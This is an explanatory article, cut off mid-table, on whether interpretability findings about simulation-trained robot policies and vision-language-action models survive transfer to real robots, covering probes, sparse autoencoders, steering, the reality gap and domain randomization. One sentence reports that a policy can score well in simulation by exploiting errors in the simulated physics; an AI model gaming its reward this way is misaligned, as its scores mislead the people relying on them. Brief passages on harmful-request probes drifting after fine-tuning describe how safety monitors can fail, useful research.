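# Do interpretations of simulation-trained robot policies survive the move to the real world?

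## What is an interpretation of a robot policy, and what changes when the policy leaves the simulator?

A robot policy is the network that turns a robot's observations into actions. For an arm that picks up a bowl, the observations are camera images, often with a written instruction such as "pick up the black bowl and place it on the plate", and the actions are small hand movements and commands to open or close the gripper. Engineers train or test many such policies in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm, the bowl and the table would look and move. An interpretation of the policy is a claim about what happens inside the network between the image and the movement, for example that one pattern of internal activity appears when the gripper is near the bowl, or that another makes the arm move down.

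A claim about the gripper and the bowl is easy to check in a simulator, because the program stores the exact position of both. On a real table, nobody has those exact positions, the images look different, and the bowl can slip. An interpretation that held in simulation may fail on the real table, and researchers can no longer run the check that supported it.

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that makes such claims about neural networks in general. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) use the term only for work that uncovers the causal mechanisms behind a model's output. They found little such work in robotics compared with language and vision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing a network into parts, describing what each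 part does, and validating the description.

### Activations, features and probes

Much of the work on robots concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot actions. OpenVLA, an open-source example with seven billion parameters, outputs seven numbers at each step, which specify the change in the hand's position and orientation, plus a gripper command. During each attempt at a task, called an episode, the simulator or the robot carries out the action, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the bowl is on the plate or time runs out.

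A policy passes its input through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input. The language model in OpenVLA has 32 layers, and each produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A token is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the next action.

A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that tracks some property of the scene, the robot or the upcoming action. For example, if activations lie further along one direction whenever the gripper holds the bowl, that direction is a feature for the grasp. Researchers look for directions because single coordinates seldom have a clear meaning. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute this to superposition, in which a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates,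 so it spreads each quantity over several coordinates that also carry other quantities.

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from activations. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran OpenVLA on ten bowl tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and collected five successful episodes of each. They paired every activation with the true state at the same time step, such as whether the bowl was on the table, in the gripper or on the plate. Then they trained two linear probes at each of 33 levels of the network, one for the objects and one for the robot's actions, and tested them on unseen episodes. Accuracy exceeded 0.90 at most layers. However, the study dropped properties true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames but did not otherwise balance the data, so a probe that always answered "false"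 would score 0.97 on a property true in 3% of frames.

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activation, not that later layers use it. Sharkey and colleagues list this gap between correlation and causation among the field's open problems.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need someone to choose the property in advance. The approach came to robotics from language models. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

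Ahmed and colleagues write the computation as follows. For an activation $x$, the encoder and decoder compute

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \alpha_i(x) = \gamma_i f_i(x), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\,u_i .$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength with which that feature is on. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be fully off. The number of features $m$ is larger than the number of coordinates in $x$. Training minimizes the loss

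$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x).$$

The loss has two terms and uses no labels. The squared distance is the reconstruction term, which grows as the sum of directions gets farther from the original activation. The sparsity term penalizes every active feature, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active.

Ahmed and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 16,384 features to one layer of OpenVLA. In the LIBERO suite of bowl tasks, about fifty features were active at a time. The dictionary left 19.5% of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained on the frames used for fitting, and 22.3% when the objects started in new places. Because it was fitted to recorded frames, it would also lack features for any activation directions that weren't needed to reconstruct those frames.

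The fit produces a list of unnamed directions. Ahmed and colleagues explain how they name them with an invented code of six numbers, $(0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5)$, for a moment when the arm is descending toward the bowl. The active features are named "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". The feature for "gripper near the bowl" is off, so this policy is about to close its gripper too early. In their experiments, a feature received a name only if the named fact was true on at least 90% of the frames where the feature fired, and the name had to pass again on held-out episodes, which are recorded attempts not used to find or name the feature. The feature had to fire on only 5% of the frames where the fact was true, so a precisely named grasp feature may still fire on only a small share of grasps. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse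 Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, caution against assuming that robot policies have perfectly separated features, because a policy can complete its task without any general understanding of it.

### Steering and circuits

Steering means setting or adding to a feature while the policy runs, to see whether the action changes as predicted. If a feature means "arm going down next", fixing it at a high value should send the arm down. Ahmed and colleagues tried this in simulation on OpenVLA for fourteen motion concepts. For twelve of them, steering one feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, while steering along random directions of equal size barely moved the arm. In another VLA, π0.5, steering moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. For example, steering the feature for motion along +x cut the share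 of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06. The feature's name still predicted which way the arm was about to go, so a feature can reliably predict an action even when steering it makes that action less likely.

A circuit is a set of network parts and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. The idea goes back to a 2020 article by Chris Olah's team at OpenAI. According to *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, the article proposed that features are directions and that weights connect them into circuits. Researchers can trace a circuit with activation patching. They run the policy on one image under two instructions, such as "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove", copy part of the activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the action changes.

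In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) copied activations between runs of OpenVLA that had different instructions in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. They measured the effect on the first of the action's seven numbers, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete switch to the other instruction. Copying the activations at the instruction words scored 0.94 at layer 8 and 0.18 from layer 16 onward. Copying those at the last token of the prompt scored 0.04 at layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 onward. Information about the goal evidently moves from the instruction words to the last token between layers 8 and 16, though this is only a rough route and not a full circuit. Patching the last token at layer 16 while the simulated arm was running redirected none of 18 attempts, because the later parts of the action could still draw on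 the original instruction words. Steering the instruction words at layer 8 redirected 12 of 18.

### Why simulators suit this work

All of these methods require a record of what was true in the scene at the moment of each activation. A simulator provides the positions, contacts, forces and friction at every step, which together are the simulator labels. Srivastava and Aqlan checked all ten possible goals at every step in simulation to identify which task the arm had carried out, whatever the instruction was. Lu and colleagues wrote short functions that turned the simulated state into 224 yes-or-no facts about the objects and 12 about the robot. Even in simulation, though, the labels describe the world, and nobody has a matching list of the network's own features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses artificial data because the true features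 of real networks are unknown.

A simulator can also return to the same starting point. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), a study of how VLAs use instructions, lists ten LIBERO tasks with fifty numbered initial states each, so another laboratory can begin from the same arrangement of objects. A researcher can then change one property and keep everything else fixed, as the study does in a condition that moves only the target object. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) reports results on LIBERO-Plus, a variant of the benchmark with separate tests for changes of camera, robot, language, light, background, noise and layout. If a feature thought to represent a bowl stops activating when only the light changes, its activation depends on something besides the bowl.

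Between trials on a real robot, a person puts a bowl back by hand, and it ends up a few millimetres from where it was, under slightly different light. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of transfer from simulation to real robots, describes exact repetition of an experiment as impossible on real systems. Labels that the simulator would provide also have to come from substitutes, such as joint sensors and object detection in the camera images.

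### The reality gap

The reality gap is the set of differences in appearance, physics, sensing and timing between a simulator and the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues define its two main components mathematically:

$$G_{\mathrm{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathrm{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\mathrm{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\mathrm{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big], \qquad G_{\mathrm{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathrm{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\mathrm{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\mathrm{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

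$T$ gives the next state of the world after action $a$ in state $s$, $O$ gives the sensor readings for a state, and $D$ measures how far two distributions differ. So $G_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ is large when the same push moves the bowl differently in the two worlds, and $G_{\mathrm{perc}}$ is large when the same bowl in the same place produces different images. The survey breaks these down further and adds actuation and system design. The parts that matter most for a table-top arm are these:

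| Part of the gap | Typical simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Ideal camera, simple materials and lighting | Lens flare, rolling-shutter distortion, real reflections |
| Contact physics | Rigid bodies, point contacts, simplified friction | Surfaces deform, friction varies with speed, a grip can stick and then slip |
| Actuators | Motors produce the commanded torque at once | Lag, backlash, dead zones, hidden filters in the motor controller |
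| Sensor noise | Random noise of fixed size | Noise that varies with surface, motion and temperature and persists over time |
| Delay | Nearly perfect communication | Late or lost messages, latency in the electronics |

These parts affect an interpretation in different ways. Appearance and sensor noise alter the policy's input directly, so they can change an activation even when the bowl is exactly where it was in simulation. Contact and actuator errors act after the policy has produced its command. A feature for "gripper closing next" could still predict the command perfectly while the real fingers lag or the bowl slides out, and the network's activations would reflect the error only when the next images arrive. Delay also misaligns the labels with the activations. Ahmed and colleagues' robot works at 20 steps a second, so a camera delay of 100 milliseconds would pair each activation with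 a bowl position two steps newer than the image behind it, and a sound feature could then look inaccurate.

The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's average reward in simulation and on the robot. A robust policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. We need separate criteria to judge whether its features are equally robust.

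### New weights or new inputs

"Moving to the real world" covers several procedures, which affect the network differently. We can write the activation as $h = g_\theta(z)$, where $z$ is the input and $\theta$ are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Some procedures change the weights $\theta$. Domain randomization varies the simulator's appearance or physics during training so that the policy tolerates conditions it has not seen. Co-training trains one policy on simulated and real data together in a chosen ratio. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of policies trained this way. Fine-tuning continues training a finished policy on a smaller, usually real, dataset. After any of these, the same image of a bowl can produce a different activation, so a direction that represented "bowl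 grasped" under the old weights may not represent it under the new ones.

Deployment does not change the policy's parameters $\theta$, only its inputs. Given the same image and instruction, the policy computes the same activation on the robot as in the simulator. A feature found in simulation can still fail on the robot, because real images may produce activations unlike any that the researcher used to find it, but its direction still belongs to the same network.

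Real projects often combine these changes. Ahmed and colleagues ran their method both in simulation and on a physical arm, but on the arm they used versions of π0.5 fine-tuned for its tasks and fitted new dictionaries to recordings from that arm. They kept the naming rule and its thresholds from simulation but not the features, so the experiment cannot show whether a feature found in simulation keeps its meaning on hardware.

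### Policies trained in simulation and VLAs tested in simulation

How a policy was trained can also affect what its features represent. Many walking robots and racing drones run policies trained from scratch in simulation, usually by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Every input that shaped such a network came from the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues credit this approach with drone controllers that beat human champions, but warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. A feature inside the policy might track one of those errors, such as a contact force that holds a simulated bowl but doesn't exist in the real world.

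OpenVLA has nearly the opposite history. It was trained on almost a million demonstrations by real robots, and the versions in the LIBERO experiments were then trained further on simulated tasks. If one of its bowl features later works on a real table, that may be because the feature formed on real images. Its success would therefore be weak evidence about a network that has never received a real image. The inputs can also differ, since a walking policy may take only joint angles and body motion, with no camera and no instruction.

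Lu and colleagues, Srivastava and Aqlan, and Ahmed and colleagues all studied VLAs. Their results apply directly to reading and testing features when labels are available, but only indirectly to policies trained entirely in a simulator.

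## What would it mean for an interpretation to survive?

Suppose a researcher studies a simulated arm and finds a feature that is on whenever the gripper holds the bowl. Setting the feature to zero makes the gripper open, and activation patching traces the feature back to a few parts of the network. This interpretation contains four claims, and on a real table each can hold or fail without the others:

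- The information is still present, so some pattern in the activations still differs between frames with the bowl in the gripper and frames without it.
- The feature still fires on the same property, so the direction found in simulation is on when the real gripper holds the real bowl and off otherwise.
- Changing the feature still changes the action as predicted, so setting it to zero still opens the gripper.
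- The same parts of the network still compute it.

A policy can encode information but make little use of it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five VLAs in simulation. A probe on the late layers identified the kind of prompt a model had received, such as a correct, empty or negated instruction, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models, where mechanistic methods failed to correct a model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

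A feature can also respond to the right property without controlling the action. When Grant and colleagues switched off single SAE features, they saw no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, which is consistent with several features carrying the same concept. A behaviour can also persist when the components that produce it change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reviews two earlier results on language models. In one, the same components tracked which object had which attribute before and after fine-tuning, but in the other, some training methods gave the model a distinct mechanism for refusing requests.

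### When the weights stay the same

If engineers copy a policy to a robot without further training, its connections and weights stay the same. But real inputs may not activate the same parts of the network, and the researcher's description may not fit what those parts do with them. A unit that switched on in every simulated grasp may stay off in a real room with dimmer light and noisier sensors. Its connections would then carry no signal, and the policy might close the gripper using other parts of the network or not close it at all. The unit may also switch on for something that never appeared in simulation, such as a hand reaching into the scene.

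If the policy keeps the same weights, the researcher can test the probe trained on simulated frames on real ones and compare it with a new probe trained on real frames. If only the new probe works, the network represents the grasp on real images, but along a different direction from the one found in simulation.

### When the weights change

After fine-tuning or co-training, a failed probe has several possible causes. Three versions of the probe help to separate them. Write $h$ for the old network's activation on an input and $h'$ for the new network's activation on the same input. The old probe computes a score $w^\top h + c$. The three tests are

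$$w^\top h' + c, \qquad w^\top (A h' + b) + c, \qquad w'^\top h' + c'.$$

The left-hand score uses the old probe unchanged. For the middle score, the researcher runs many images through both networks and fits $A$ and $b$ so that $Ah' + b$ is as close as possible to $h$. This linear alignment needs pairs of activations but no labels. The right-hand score uses a new probe, with parameters $w'$ and $c'$, which needs labels for training. Calculating any of the three scores also requires some labelled frames. Both networks should see the same images, because otherwise the effect of a change of scene can't be separated from the effect of the change of weights.

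The accuracies in this table are invented. The property is "bowl grasped". Half of the test frames show a grasp, so guessing scores 0.50. The old probe scored 0.95 on the old network.

| Old probe, unchanged | Old probe after alignment | New probe | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | The old direction still works |
| 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.95 | The information is present, but its direction has moved |
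| 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.94 | The information is present, but the alignment misses it |
| 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | No linear probe finds the information: it may be gone or in a nonlinear form |

An alignment can fail to capture the grasp because the fit minimizes the total error over all coordinates, and the grasp may account for very little of that error. If instead the aligned probe works well and the new one works poorly, the new probe was probably badly trained. The aligned probe is itself a linear function of $h'$, so a new linear probe with enough data can work too.

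Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base language models and applied them unchanged to successors that developers had trained further. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ would by itself leave a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between the two groups, which is still 0.82 at 35°. So a measured rotation does not show that a probe has failed. However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift that pushed every score above a robot's alarm threshold would leave it unchanged.

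The probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did much worse, falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An alignment without labels restored their accuracy in all nine cases, while a pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to move its activations toward their own reconstruction. Even new probes then lost accuracy, although the model predicted text as well as before. Similarly, a robot's unchanged success rate would not show that its features had survived.

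Even a probe that works unchanged may detect something other than what it is named for. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. Similarly, a probe for "bowl grasped" could be detecting the height of the hand, and it would pass all three tests as long as the arm lifts its hand after every grasp.

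A probe can also be compared with the network's own output. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) makes this comparison on a classifier. If a new probe succeeds where the network's final layer fails, the information is there but the final layer isn't using it effectively. For a policy, the equivalent would be a probe that detects a slipped bowl while the arm carries on toward the plate.

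### Precision, recall and the base rate

A name such as "bowl grasped" is a claim about when a feature fires, and a researcher can score it by counting frames. Let $F$ be the frames on which the feature fires and $X$ the frames on which the name is true. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|X|}.$$

Precision is the share of firings on which the bowl is in the gripper. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of grasps on which the feature fires. Both depend on the threshold an activation must reach to count as a firing. Ahmed and colleagues therefore make the threshold part of the name and keep it fixed on held-out episodes, so a researcher who chose a new threshold for the real robot would be testing a new name. Ahmed and colleagues also require the firings to come from several episodes, so that one unusual attempt cannot confirm a name.

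High precision alone is a weak test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a language-model feature that an automatic method named "third-person singular verbs", but it actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is such a verb, so the name is correct whenever the feature fires, and precision is perfect. But the feature fires on almost no other verbs of that kind, so recall is close to zero.

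Names can do badly on both measures. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Even the explanations that GPT-4 rated best had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Intervening on the neurons gave no evidence that they played the causal role the explanations implied.

Precision has another weakness that matters for any comparison between a simulator and a robot: it depends on how common the property is. If the property holds in a share $p$ of frames, the feature's hit rate is $r$, and it fires falsely on a share $f$ of the other frames, then

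$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a feature has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-firing rate of 0.01. If 300 of 1,000 simulated frames show a grasp, it fires on 240 of them and on 7 of the other 700, so its precision is 240/247, or 0.97. If the real arm spends more time waiting and approaching, perhaps only 50 of 1,000 frames show a grasp. With the same two rates, the feature then fires on 40 of those frames and on an average of 9.5 of the other 950, and its precision falls to 0.81.

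The feature has not changed, but its name would pass Ahmed and colleagues' precision floor of 0.90 in simulation and fail it on the robot. With these hit and false-firing rates, the name fails whenever grasps make up less than about 10% of frames. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem, as does recomputing precision for the same share of grasps in both settings. Label errors and small samples can also change the measured rates.

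### When an account fits only one dataset

Reweighting cannot fix a label that was only true of one kind of input. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They fed BERT, an early language model, sentences from several collections and read the ten from each that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels showed people handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection on its own suggested a clear meaning, but across four collections the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

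Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the activation space. The four collections occupy different regions, and a simple linear classifier can tell most of them apart. The most extreme sentences along any direction therefore come from a different region for each collection, and nearby sentences tend to be similar whatever the direction. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82% versus 80%). They distinguish global concepts, which follow a direction throughout the space, from dataset-level concepts, which follow it only in the region one dataset occupies. Simulated and real camera images may well occupy different regions too. If so, a "bowl grasped" direction that works on every simulated frame could still be a dataset-level concept, and only real frames can rule that out.

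Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related problem in explanations of how a network computes its output. They trained small language models to match brackets, then simplified the part that looks up the matching bracket by keeping only its strongest dimensions. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the original needed.

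A different simplification made the opposite error. When Friedman and colleagues replaced the model's graded attention to earlier brackets with attention to a single bracket, the simplified version slightly outperformed the original on deeper nesting. So an interpretation that matches a policy in simulation could predict failures that never happen on the robot, or miss ones that do.

One cause is that networks represent some features more strongly than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple case. A network could identify an easy feature perfectly from only two principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until at least four components were kept. In a policy, a faint signal for a slipping grip might add almost no variance in simulation,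 where the bowl rarely slips, but matter a great deal on a real table.

Sparse autoencoders depend on data in the same way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers had found with chat-formatted text and that failed to generalize when the same model read ordinary web text. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that dictionaries fitted from different random starting points find less consistent features when their training text goes beyond what the model has learned. A dictionary fitted to simulated frames and one fitted to real frames may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the reality gap. Fitting two dictionaries to the same frames would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

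Researchers have already had a dispute of this kind about robot policies. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that most SAE features in VLAs fire only on a narrow set of episodes or scenes. The study classed at most one in ten features as general, and fewer than one in two hundred in OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to the study's method, which averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector. When they treated tokens separately, they found many more features that were general.

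*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) fitted a dictionary to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet's activations on text alone, and the dictionary still generalized to activations from images. The paper calls this observation very preliminary. The jump from text to images looks larger than the jump from simulated images to real ones, so the result is a reason to test old features on real frames before fitting new ones. But it is weak evidence about a policy trained only in simulation, because Claude had learned from both text and images.

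### Assumptions that VLAs may break

Most of these tools come from language models, and their numbers can mean something different in a robot policy. VLAs take several kinds of input and often combine a transformer with a diffusion-based part that generates actions. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues give this as part of the reason why findings from language models don't carry over trivially. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists seven properties of language models that the tools rely on, labels them as cautions A1 to A7, and sorts VLAs into seven architecture types according to which cautions apply. Depending on their design, VLAs lack between two and six of these properties. The problem is easy to overlook because the tools still produce plausible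 numbers.

A language model has one residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that passes through the network, while many VLAs have two networks, a vision-language backbone and an "action expert" that generates the movements. The action expert of SmolVLA, a small open VLA, alternates between layers that read from the backbone and layers that relate the action tokens to each other, whereas a language model's layers all have the same design. A language model also produces each output in a single pass, but *DiMaS* (2026) describes action experts that start from random noise and refine it over several denoising steps. Each activation in such an expert therefore has a step number as well as a layer and a position.

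The other two properties concern the output. A language model has one unembedding matrix, which converts its last activation into scores for words. A tool called the logit lens applies that matrix to earlier layers to see which word scores highest there. A policy that outputs continuous movements has no words to score. It also has no verifiable target token (a single correct next word against which to measure the effect of an intervention), because many slightly different paths will bring a gripper to the same bowl.

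For such a policy, the claim that "the feature still fires" is incomplete unless the researcher specifies the network and the denoising step. If a researcher compares step one in simulation with step ten on the robot, any difference could come from the mismatched steps rather than the move to the real world.

How tokens are treated matters just as much. π0.5 plans 50 action tokens at a time, and Grant and colleagues fitted SAEs to the average of all 50. The SAEs scored well on the usual measure, explaining more than 95% of the variance, but when the policy ran on their reconstructed activations, its average success in simulation fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. In SmolVLA the choice hardly mattered. Success was 67.2% with separate tokens and 66.4% with averages.

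An account of how π0.5 times its grasp that was built on the averaged dictionary would already be invalid in simulation, so we would learn nothing about the reality gap from its failure on a real arm. The same is true of a feature that was misnamed in simulation. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its usual location vary together in the features that a VLA learns. If the simulated bowl always starts in the same area of the table, a feature named "bowl" may actually respond to that area. The feature would then stay off when the real bowl is somewhere else, but moving the bowl in the simulator would have exposed the same mistake.

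## What does domain randomization do to a policy's internal features?

Domain randomization makes researchers less likely to mislabel a feature because of a property it varies. For example, a policy can't find a bowl by its colour when the colour keeps changing, so a feature that seems to detect bowls is less likely to be detecting their colour. But randomization also changes the policy's weights, so an interpretation of a policy trained on plain visuals may not hold for one trained on randomized visuals.

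*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) is an early, detailed comparison of simulated robot arms trained with and without visual randomization. The researchers tested both kinds on unfamiliar scenes and then examined their networks. They worked entirely in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, so they did not run the policies or examine their features on a real robot.

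### Forty networks that reach for a red ball

The task was to move a robot's hand to within 10 cm of a red ball. One robot, Fetch, moved its hand in small steps towards a ball on a table. The other, Jaco, had a harder task, because its policy controlled the speeds of six joints and the ball could be anywhere in a cube 40 cm wide. Every policy received a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels, and half also received the joint state (the positions, angles and velocities of the arm's joints). Dai and colleagues trained five networks, from different random seeds, in each of the eight combinations of two robots, two kinds of visuals and two kinds of input.

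In the randomized settings, the simulator changed the colours and textures at every time step on every surface except the ball. It never varied the lighting, the reflections, the camera position or the physics. The table shows the share of test targets that the policies reached within 20 steps, averaged over the five networks.

| Robot | Randomized visuals | Joint state | Plain visuals | Yellow ball added | Red cube added | Gaussian noise | Camera moved 20 cm |
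|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | No | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.980 | 0.008 |
| Fetch | No | Yes | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.243 | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Fetch | Yes | No | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.913 | 0.985 | 0.093 |
| Fetch | Yes | Yes | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.970 | 0.153 |
| Jaco | No | No | 0.995 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.635 | 0.394 |
| Jaco | No | Yes | 0.995 | 0.451 | 0.258 | 0.478 | 0.399 |
| Jaco | Yes | No | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.636 | 0.575 | 0.141 |
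| Jaco | Yes | Yes | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.970 | 0.896 | 0.356 |

Randomization helped most against distracting objects. It also helped the Jaco policies with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random error to each pixel value. The noise lowered their performance by 36 to 52 percentage points without randomization and by only 8 to 10 with it. This result is limited evidence about real cameras, whose noise varies with the surface and persists over time. Moving the camera badly hurt every policy, even those trained on randomized visuals, which had never included a moved camera.

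The Jaco policies trained on randomized visuals without joint-state input were almost perfect on randomized visuals but reached only 65.0% of the targets on the simulator's plain ones. This was unexpected because engineers randomize visuals in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation, and plain surfaces should be an easy case. The policies had overfitted to the randomized images, and changing the visuals only once per episode left the same gap. A feature that works on thousands of randomized scenes may therefore still need testing on simple ones.

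### What the "target" features responded to

Dai and colleagues concluded that the Jaco policies without randomization mainly detected large red areas, and the distractor results support this. For Jaco policies without randomization or joint-state input, a yellow distractor ball cut success to 0.281, while a blue one cut it only to 0.720. In a camera image, yellow is a mixture of red and green, but blue contains no red. If the target is the only large red object in a simulated scene, a feature for "red" will look like a feature for "target", however many frames from that scene are examined.

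The Fetch networks trained with domain randomization also had more structured filters, which are small pattern detectors that a network applies across the whole image. Dai and colleagues used activation maximization, which starts from random pixels and adjusts them until a chosen filter responds strongly. Without randomization, many second-layer filters in the Fetch networks produced mostly red images. With randomization, the images contained oriented red and blue edges, and some resembled the red ball against a blue-green background. The Jaco networks had structured filters even without randomization, perhaps because their task was harder.

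Randomization could also change which input a network used to locate its own arm. When Dai and colleagues made the Jaco arm invisible, the success rate of policies with joint-state input fell to 0.001 without randomization but still reached 0.916 with it. An account of how the network computes the hand's position from the image might therefore be correct for the non-randomized policies but wrong for the randomized ones. With the Fetch robot, however, the success rate of the corresponding randomized policies fell to 0.023. Dai and colleagues also caution that an invisible arm is unfamiliar to the network, so a fall in success doesn't prove that the network had been using the image of the arm.

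### Memory

The networks in the study had an LSTM, a recurrent layer that updates a hidden state at every step, so a policy can use earlier images as well as the current one. To test whether the policies used this memory, Dai and colleagues held the hidden state constant at its average value. They chose the average rather than zero because zero might be an unusual input for the layers that follow.

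| Robot | Joint state | Plain visuals in training: normal → constant state | Randomized visuals in training: normal → constant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | 1.000 → 0.988 | 0.983 → 0.658 |
| Fetch | Yes | 1.000 → 0.990 | 0.997 → 0.838 |
| Jaco | No | 0.995 → 0.919 | 0.650 → 0.422 |
| Jaco | Yes | 0.995 → 0.943 | 0.991 → 0.746 |

Removing memory hardly affected the policies trained on plain visuals, but those trained on randomized visuals lost 16 to 33 percentage points. Dai and colleagues note that such a test can't identify the strategy a network uses. The network may combine several images to find the ball while the colours around it keep changing. Unlike some recurrent policies trained with randomized physics, these policies didn't have to use memory to infer friction or mass, because the physics never varied.

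In a policy that uses its memory, the same image can produce different activations depending on the frames before it. If a feature differs between single frames from two settings, the only reason may be that the preceding frames differed, so a researcher has to record those too.

### Overlapping activations

Dai and colleagues also measured whether a network's activations depended on the visual conditions. They call the activations "entangled" when those from different conditions, such as normal and noisy images, lie close together. Entanglement in this sense is a sign of invariance, meaning that the network represents the scene similarly however it looks. Other researchers sometimes use the word for a different property, in which a single neuron carries several concepts.

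Let $x_n$ be the position of an activation and $y_n$ the test condition it came from. The score can be written as

$$S = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B} \ln \frac{\sum_{a \neq n,\; y_a = y_n} e^{-\|x_n - x_a\|^2/T}}{\sum_{b \neq n} e^{-\|x_n - x_b\|^2/T}} .$$

$B$ is the number of activations, and $T$ sets how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance. The fraction is the share of the total neighbour weight that belongs to neighbours from the same condition as the activation. If each condition forms a separate cluster, the fraction is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. If a third of the weight comes from the same condition, the score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

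| Robot | Joint state | First convolutional layer: plain → randomized | Fully connected layer: plain → randomized | LSTM: plain → randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.68 → 0.92 |
| Fetch | Yes | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 1.15 |
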